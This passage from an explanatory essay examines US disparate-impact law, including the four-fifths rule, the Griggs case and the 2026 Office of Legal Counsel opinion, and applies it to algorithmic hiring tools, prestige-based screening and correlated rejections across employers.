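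The Court had some evidence about validity, because white employees without diplomas had joined the better departments before the requirement existed. In the 16 months after July 1965, non-graduates made up almost the same share of promoted white employees as of the white workforce. A firm that recruits only at target schools can't make this comparison. The evidence was weak because the station had only about 80 white employees and Duke Power normally promoted people by seniority, which would hide any difference in performance.

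### What each side has to prove

Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. A lawsuit now has three steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the legal term for adverse impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out these steps and then argues for a narrower reading of each.

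The first step can be hard for someone rejected by a hiring model. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court ruled that workers could not rely on the racial make-up of the workforce and had to identify the practice responsible. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether the model used the university's name. The 1991 Act helps a little, because it allows a court to treat a whole selection process as one practice if its elements can't be separated.

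In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which accept three kinds of evidence that a selection method is valid. A criterion study shows that the method predicts performance, a content study shows that it samples the work itself, and a construct study shows that it measures a trait the job requires. An employer could hardly defend a preference for famous universities with a content study, since having attended one is not part of an analyst's work. The employer would have to show that graduates of these universities perform better, or that attendance measures an ability that matters in the job. The Guidelines set 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion study, including how the employer measured performance and whether it corrected for range restriction.

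### The four-fifths rule

Enforcement agencies compare groups by their selection rates. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that the usual standard for adverse impact is met when one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant.

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply to a firm that accepts only graduates of elite universities. The filter passes 60 from group A (12%) and 30 from group B (6%).

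impact ratio = 6% / 12% = 0.50

The ratio is well below 0.80. To test for significance, divide the difference between the rates by its standard error, using the overall pass rate of 9%:

*z* = (0.12 − 0.06) / √(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.3

A *z* above 1.96 counts as significant, so the filter has an adverse impact on group B. To reach a ratio of 0.80, the filter would have to pass 48 people from group B instead of 30. With only 100 applicants from each group, the ratio would still be 0.50, but *z* would be about 1.5 and the difference could be due to chance. A small firm can therefore use the same filter for years before anyone can demonstrate its effect.

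Selective employers are more likely to fall below the four-fifths threshold. If two groups' scores follow normal distributions with averages half a standard deviation apart, a cut-off that passes 50% of the higher-scoring group passes 31% of the other, a ratio of 0.62. A cut-off that passes only 10% of the higher-scoring group passes about 3.7% of the other, a ratio of 0.37.

A low ratio only moves the case to the second step, where the employer has to justify the filter. A case comparing rich and poor applicants never gets that far, because Title VII covers only race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the federal laws on age and disability don't cover social class either. Among American students with top test scores, those from middle-class families attend Ivy-Plus colleges at about a third of the rate of those from the richest 1%. If a firm interviewed only Ivy-Plus graduates,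 the ratio between these two groups would be far below four-fifths, but a middle-class applicant could challenge the filter under these laws only if it also disadvantaged a protected group.

### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since stopped bringing them. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional, in an opinion written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

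The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department discarded a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was racial discrimination. The Office would therefore reserve disparate-impact liability for practices that suggest intentional discrimination. It would let an employer defend any practice that reasonably serves a valid purpose. The applicant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would work just as well at no greater cost.

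The opinion lists aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation as presumptively job-related, although Duke Power lost its case over a high school requirement. It explains *Griggs* by citing a serious risk of intentional discrimination at the company, which had segregated its jobs and facilities and introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. The opinion doesn't mention famous universities, but if SAT scores are presumptively job-related, an employer could argue that a degree from a university that selects students by their SAT scores is too. Under this reading, the firm with the 12% and 6% pass rates would need only a plausible reason, rather than the validation study it would need under the Guidelines.

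The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Applicants can still sue employers on their own, and states can still enforce their own laws (National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026)). Former leaders of the agency called the opinion a risk to employers (Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026)). In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues that Title VII sets the same test for software as for any other screen: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

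The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Its July 2026 agenda scheduled a final rule for November, to take effect in January 2027, so on that timetable the Guidelines remain in force in December 2026. The law firm Ogletree stresses that withdrawal would not change Title VII. Employers would still have to justify a practice with a disparate impact, but would lose the official method for doing so. Courts might continue to use the Guidelines' principles, and the EEOC says its decision would not affect how other agencies apply them.

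### Software vendors, local rules and the EU

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be liable along with the employers that use its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to firms that used its software. His degree is from Morehouse, a historically Black college, so his education section could reveal his race even if the model's input never states it. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Age claims fall under a separate statute, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address.

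New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes the results. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no evidence that the tool predicts performance, so a tool that chose applicants at random would do well in the audit because its selection rates would be roughly equal across groups. According to research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, employers' discretion to decide that the law doesn't apply to them has limited its effect.

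Some states go further than current federal policy. California's regulations of October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools, including the defence that a practice is job-related. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The postcode rule blocks one way a model could recover information that an employer has deleted.

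The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, document the system's accuracy and make human oversight possible. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Whether they already bind employers and vendors depends on the outcome of that proposal. Accuracy under the Act depends on the provider's stated purpose for the system, so a model that accurately predicts whom recruiters would interview could meet the requirement without predicting who does good work.

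| Rule | Comparison of selection rates | Evidence that the method predicts performance |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII under *Griggs* and the 1991 Act | Applicant must show a disparity | Employer must show that the practice is job-related |
| Uniform Guidelines | Four-fifths rule | Validation study if there is adverse impact |
| Title VII as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | Applicant must show a disparity and prove its cause | Presumed unless the practice is irrational |
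| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly audit | None |
| EU AI Act | Checks for bias, no fixed ratio | Documented accuracy, but not necessarily at predicting performance |

### Adverse impact without résumés

Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, obtained data on real decisions made by hiring software from one vendor, pymetrics. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks; the software did not read résumés. One of the vendor's 555 models then labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend", and employers were unlikely to consider anyone with the second label.

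Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But the four-fifths rule applies to each job separately. If a vendor recommends 60% of White and 40% of Black applicants for a finance job, and the reverse for a warehouse job with as many applicants of each race, the pooled rates are equal even though both jobs show adverse impact. Among positions with enough data, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% and against Asian applicants in 5.3%.

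Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black people, and Asian applicants sent 14.74% of theirs to positions with adverse impact against Asian people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the first figure as 26% of Black applicants, but that figure is a share of applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. Only 40% of applicants reported their race, so the true numbers are probably larger. The auditing instructions for New York's law appear to pool a vendor's data across employers, which would hide the disparities the researchers found.

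Deleting university names doesn't guarantee that a hiring model is fair. These models never used university names, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one before using it. The vendor's training method may partly explain the disparities. Each model learned to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in the vendor's database. If a bank had hired those employees from a few target schools, the model could learn to prefer people who play the games the way those schools' graduates do. The study doesn't show how often this happened. The researchers also didn't measure whether the scores predicted job performance, so an employer might be able to justify some of the disparities at the second step of a lawsuit.

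### Correlated rejections

When many employers use the same vendor, an applicant whom one model rejects may be rejected by the others too. Among people who applied to four positions that used pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The software rejected about 42% of applications, so if each decision were independent and every position equally strict, only 0.42<sup>4</sup>, or about 3%, would be rejected all four times, and about one in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times. The results are linked partly because the vendor reused each person's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one company.

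Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, applicants failed everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that correlated rejection may therefore be specific to centralized software. But the earlier experiment used résumés designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. If half of all applicants faced a 20% chance of rejection at each firm and the other half a 64% chance, the average would still be 42%, but 8.5% of applicants would be rejected by all four firms they applied to, even if the firms decided independently. Some of the excess could therefore come from differences between applicants that human recruiters would also have noticed.

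The researchers also scored 939 sampled applicants with 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a simulation where people applied only to jobs related to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

Language models may have a similar effect even when they come from different companies. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten small open models pairs of invented candidates for 76 occupations and asked which one to call back. Training the models to follow instructions raised the share of candidates whom all ten rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. This agreement could reflect good judgment, because one candidate in each pair must lose and ten perfect judges would reject the same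 one. The increase seemed to come mainly from skills and fields of study. But the training also made the models less likely to choose older candidates, and the share rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

The reasoning of Bone and colleagues also applies to university prestige, though they did not test it. About a third of the evaluators Rivera interviewed ignored prestige. An applicant from an ordinary university applying to five such firms, each of which assigned an evaluator at random, would have an 87% chance of reaching at least one who ignored it (1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup>). If all five firms bought the same model and it penalized ordinary universities, the applicant would face the penalty five times. Discrimination law offers little help, since being rejected everywhere is not in itself illegal.

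### When is a valid credential fair?

Some people hold that an employer is fair if it predicts performance accurately and hires whoever it expects to do best. Two applicants with the same expected performance then have the same chance of being hired, whatever their family or schooling. They argue that the employer did not create the inequalities in applicants' education, and that hiring a weaker candidate to make up for them leaves colleagues and customers worse off. The Court in *Griggs* agreed with part of this, writing that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of minority origins.

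This view defends accurate prediction, so it gives little support to hiring by university name, which does not predict performance very accurately. If the name correlates 0.16 with performance, as in the earlier illustration, the higher-ranked of two random applicants will be the better worker only about 55% of the time. The view also rules out differential prediction, which gives people with equal prospects unequal chances.

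Others object that even an accurate predictor can pass on unequal opportunity. The *Griggs* opinion noted that Duke Power's Black employees had received an inferior education in segregated schools. If that education had made them worse at the better jobs, a valid test would have turned the state's discrimination in schooling into lower wages, which would have limited what the workers could do for their children. Elite hiring can work the same way, because a job at a famous firm pays for the next generation's tutors and is itself a prestige marker. On this view, a validation study can't settle whether a practice is fair, because it takes the applicants' unequal starting points as given.

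Where unequal opportunity has produced unequal skill, there is a convincing argument that the remedy belongs in the schools, since a hospital can't appoint a less capable surgeon to make up for the surgeon's bad schooling. The argument is much weaker where only the credential is unequal. Suppose a university admitted one applicant partly because a parent had studied there, and rejected another who was just as able. Preferring the first applicant does nothing for an employer's customers. If the employer could measure skill directly, it could ignore that part of the credential's value without any loss in performance.

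The third step of a disparate-impact lawsuit reflects a compromise: an employer may use a proxy that excludes many people from some group only if no equally valid, less exclusionary measure exists. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues combined data on six selection methods: ability tests, biodata, structured interviews, and tests of conscientiousness, integrity and situational judgement. They estimated how well different combinations would predict job performance and how often each would select Black and White applicants. Leaving out ability tests generally had little or no effect on validity and substantially reduced adverse impact. By that standard, an employer that can use the other methods would have trouble defending an ability test.

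Berry and colleagues, who included Sackett, used Sackett's lower validity figures. If his critics are right, dropping the tests would sacrifice more validity. Even with the lower figures, reaching an impact ratio of 0.80 required giving up some validity. The compromise standard doesn't require an employer to go that far, because it requires only changes that don't reduce performance. The first two views disagree about whether to accept a small loss in performance for a more equal result, and the data can't settle that disagreement.

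The study did not include university prestige, but its reasoning suggests that using a university's name would be hard to defend where an employer already uses several good methods. Suppose those methods together correlate 0.47 with performance. Adding a name with a validity of 0.16 would raise the correlation to √(0.47² + 0.16²), or about 0.50, if the name were uncorrelated with the other methods. If it correlated 0.30 with their combined score, the gain would be less than 0.001.

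Screening by school name costs the employer almost nothing. A firm with 5,000 applicants can't give them all structured interviews, so the fair comparison is with other inexpensive ways of making a first cut, such as a scored questionnaire about past experience, a short online task, or a different model using the same data. At the Fortune 500 firm, the exploring model chose nearly six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants as the supervised model, and chance could explain the difference in the two models' estimated hiring rates.

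An applicant who proposes such an alternative in court has to show that it works as well, which usually requires the employer's own records of applicants and their later performance. The Office of Legal Counsel would make this harder, because it thinks the employer should win whenever the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.
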